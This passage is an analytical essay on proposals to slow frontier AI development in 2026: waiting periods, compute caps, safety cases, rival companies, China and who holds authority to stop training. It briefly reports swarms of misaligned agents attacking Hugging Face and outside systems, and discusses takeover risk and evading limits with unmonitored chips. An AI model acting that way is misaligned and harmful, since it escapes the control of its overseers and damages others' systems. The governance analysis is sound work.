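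Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property rights count only while someone enforces them, and that today the enforcers are people who can refuse. The example of pensioners doesn't test this claim, because they vote in countries that still depend on their children's work. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose one source of bargaining power, but in no country have citizens lost nearly all of them at once. The argument is a reasoned forecast with almost no direct evidence yet. It also depends on AI replacing people in almost every job, including in the police and the army, and current use is far from that.

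Governments could watch their tax revenue for signs that they are becoming less dependent on people who work. Rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come from wages. If that share fell steadily while taxes on AI companies made up the difference, this dependence would be starting to weaken. Voters could still respond at that stage because governments would still need most of them. They could, for instance, give every citizen a legal claim to part of the new revenue.

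## Whether the acceleration can be slowed

Society could also keep up with AI if AI advanced more slowly. The fourth premise of the case for alarm is that developers and governments will not let that happen. For years they gave little reason to doubt this, but in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast, and one of these companies took small steps to slow itself down.

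### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk founded a new one, xAI, the same year.

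In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a more modest statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to use them. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, without halting development.

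Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* breaks the statement into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. Someone can accept the first two and still reject the third, for example because they think every available way to slow down is too weak or would give China the lead.

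In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. But he argued that with the models of 2026 to study, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

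His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the first step, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening an epidemic's curve, and complained two months later that nobody knew what it would mean in practice.

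### Waiting periods

Amodei's most specific answer came at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a possible US law that included a waiting period. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During the wait, Anthropic can still test the model, sell it or use it for safety research.

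A waiting period puts a delay into recursive self-improvement. Delay weakens a correction, as the stick-balancing model showed, but it weakens reinforcing feedback too. Suppose that AI capability *C* grows only because AI does the research, and that the newest model a company may use for research is *L* months old:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a\,C(t-L)$$

If *C* would double every four months without a wait, it doubles every 4.3 months with a 14-day wait, every 5.2 months with a 60-day wait and every 5.7 months with a 90-day wait. Three doublings, which would otherwise take a year, take about four weeks longer with the 14-day wait, 3.6 months longer with the 60-day wait and 5.2 months longer with the 90-day wait. At any moment the company loses only the difference between its newest model and a slightly older one, but this loss compounds over time.

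The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, gets similar results with a much more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to the full automation of AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

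| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | not estimated |

Lifland estimates about two months for the whole range from 60 to 90 days, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work. All his figures are medians of wide distributions. They assume that the longer rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposed rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make a series of small improvements and use each one immediately.

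The estimates also depend on how fast AI would otherwise advance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI research will probably become fully automated during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it. They moved their forecast earlier because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. If AI is contributing less to progress than they think, a waiting period would slow progress less but would also be less necessary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose a waiting period.

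These waits are all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the simple equation above, a nine-month wait increases the doubling time from 4 months to 8.4. The public would probably get new models before the companies used them for research, which would give outsiders time to find the models' faults.

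A short wait may still be useful for checking a model, though METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models count, separate capabilities research from other work and make sure nobody uses the new model too soon, all of which a longer wait would also require.

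### Limits on computing power

A government or company can also slow AI by limiting the computing power used to improve it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that a company be allowed to use at most 15% of its computing power for research and training that make models more capable. The rest would go to customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a hypothetical company uses 64% for capabilities, so the cap would cut the computing power for that work by more than three quarters. By the paper's rough estimate, a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway phase of recursive self-improvement, by a year.

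That is several times the effect of the 60-day wait, and it reaches the lower end of Amodei's range. But a cap set as a percentage becomes looser as a company buys more chips. If the company in the example doubled its total computing power every year, it would be using as much of it on capabilities as before within about two years. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this, but it would hurt fast-growing companies more than others, so those companies would resist it harder.

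In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research.

Either rule is easy to evade if nobody can see what a company's computers are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could break a waiting period by running the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. He wants companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and to let outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to classify each job, which is difficult because much safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project's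 earlier proposal addresses this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of work they count as safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then be funding work its competitors could use.

Rules that reserve computing power for safety research might reduce risk mainly by increasing that research, rather than by slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can move computing power to safety research from either customers or capabilities research. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at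 most one more percentage point.

On these numbers, companies could get nearly all the benefit without slowing capabilities research, although a 51% chance of catastrophe would be a strong reason not to continue at all. Gan's model also limits how long the regulator may delay any capability, so it cannot show what a slowdown of many years would achieve. And it assumes that safety research makes steady use of extra computing power, which is uncertain if researchers are short of ideas.

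### Safety cases and delayed training

Waiting periods and caps apply whether or not a particular model is dangerous. A government could instead require a "safety case", an argument from the developer that its model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside auditors would assess the argument, and the developer would have to stop until it had dealt with their objections. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or public release of a frontier model if the risk is unacceptable. This approach seems ideal because it would stop only the models that are too dangerous.

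In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks such pacing would fail in practice. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous development would then probably continue with official approval. A rule that blocks only the use of a model also would not stop thieves from stealing the model or the methods behind it from a company with poor security. And if auditors wait for clear signs of danger, there may be too little time to arrange an international slowdown.

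These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but some of them apply to every method of slowing AI. Somebody has to judge how long a waiting period should be or when to lift a cap, and companies would pressure that person too. But auditors can check a model's age or the number of chips in use much more objectively than whether a model is safe.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a limit on risk that would require each company to keep its chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover below about 1% a month. In the group's example, even under this limit, three companies each running a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would create a total risk of about 42%. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The group chose 1% not because it considers that level safe but because the United States might manage it alone while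 staying ahead of China.

Anthropic has also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that this is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both may be right, because Anthropic could lose customers during the delay, but its researchers can go on improving their methods and train a better model in January.

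The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay also let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If those fixes prevent the theft of even one frontier model, they will have done more than two or three days of delay could. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell from Amodei's essay, which is a good argument for verified reports on computing power.

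### Rival companies

Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends for everyone. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares briefly fell below their initial price that month. Amodei opposes a complete halt. He argues that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

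Olle Häggström (2026) finds this indefensible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of models will bring AI beyond human control. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, people would gain 84 days in total. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the November essay, he thought the 50 should have been 85. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or prevent that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

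A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to defend Anthropic's decision to keep developing AI. The commenter supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, continuing gives an overall chance of about 67%, compared with 60% if it stops.

This assumes that the others would carry on as before. Häggström supports a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), whose advocates hope that one company's decision to stop would change what governments and competitors do. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, stopping is the better bet if it has more than about a 22% chance of causing that slowdown. All these percentages are guesses, but they show where the two sides differ. Häggström's moral principle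 would apply even if stopping changed nothing, whereas the practical case for stopping depends on whether others would follow.

Amodei believes that companies copy each other's good practices, partly because they compete for staff who care about safety. The record on embedded evaluators supports him so far. OpenAI promised the same day to follow Anthropic, and in November it announced agreements with four outside groups. But hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races in order to set a good example also encourages others to race.

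An agreement to slow down would remove the fear of losing ground, but competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, which exists to protect customers from such deals. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

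Slowing down might even suit people who want AI to advance quickly. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) writes, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The argument has some merit. American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although orders had already been falling. If an AI disaster led to a similar reaction, a few months of caution beforehand would have been a small delay by comparison. But the argument works only for people who expect an accident that is bad enough to cause a backlash and still leaves survivors who can resume development.

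### China

Opponents of pacing fear that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most, and the AI Futures Project puts it at 4 to 8 months. A 90-day waiting period that delayed white-collar automation by five months could use up most or all of a lead that size if China continued at the same speed.

But China would probably not carry on at the same speed. Its companies train models on the answers of American ones and use methods discovered in American labs, so a slower American frontier would give them less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted completely, China would need about a year to catch up. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by governments. If they race ahead, China could steal the most dangerous models almost as soon as they exist, whereas a company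 that slowed its research while improving its security might end up with a larger lead. A slowdown would therefore not necessarily give the lead away, but the United States can gain only about a year by acting alone.

Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips and seems to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees. He expects learning to build superintelligence safely to take many years, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the kind of agreement he has in mind, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public.

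Such an agreement could provide far more time than any American rule, but it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to find secret data centres, and the computing power that countries were not using for AI research would accumulate. If the agreement broke down, a country could turn all of it to research at once, and progress might then be faster than if nobody had ever slowed down. The United States and China have so far taken a much smaller step. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a White House plan for a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union, though deeply hostile, accepted more than that in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

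### Who has the authority

The ability to stop an AI system is useless if nobody is in a position to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between technical control, which means people can monitor and stop a system, and institutional control, which means identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. OpenAI had considerable technical control in July. It could have stopped its tests weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff advised against stopping. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that senior people at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before any of its models attacked outside systems.

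Embedded evaluators improve the information available but add no authority to act on it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it can make narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that bank supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay, can escalate a concern through warnings and orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or require more capital. They found no AI laboratory that has named anyone outside the company who can stop anything.

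Regulators can also fail to use the authority they have. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concern about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask companies to begin by publishing who can stop a training run or a release. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions. It would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed it, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. The first stage would not slow anyone down, but it would expose any company in which nobody has the power to stop a training run or a release.

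The US government could give someone that power, but President Trump has chosen not to. On 29 September 2026 he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
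- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, though they resemble a well-run bank's safeguards and might have caught OpenAI's problem earlier. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, but it mentions that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The same day, Basu reports, he vowed not to "stifle" AI. His adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

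A future administration or Congress could go further, though perhaps not quickly. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the project's blog is more pessimistic, arguing that nobody has ever used the existing statutes to slow a technology, that a federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months to write, and that a single judge could then suspend it. An anonymous comment is weak evidence about the law, but that timing is ordinary for federal rules. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a rule the government began writing now could take effect after AI had already automated the research the rule was meant to slow.

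For now, the companies themselves decide whether to slow down. Anthropic has promised to extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. METR's staff can tell the public what they find at Anthropic, but Anthropic alone will decide whether to start training.
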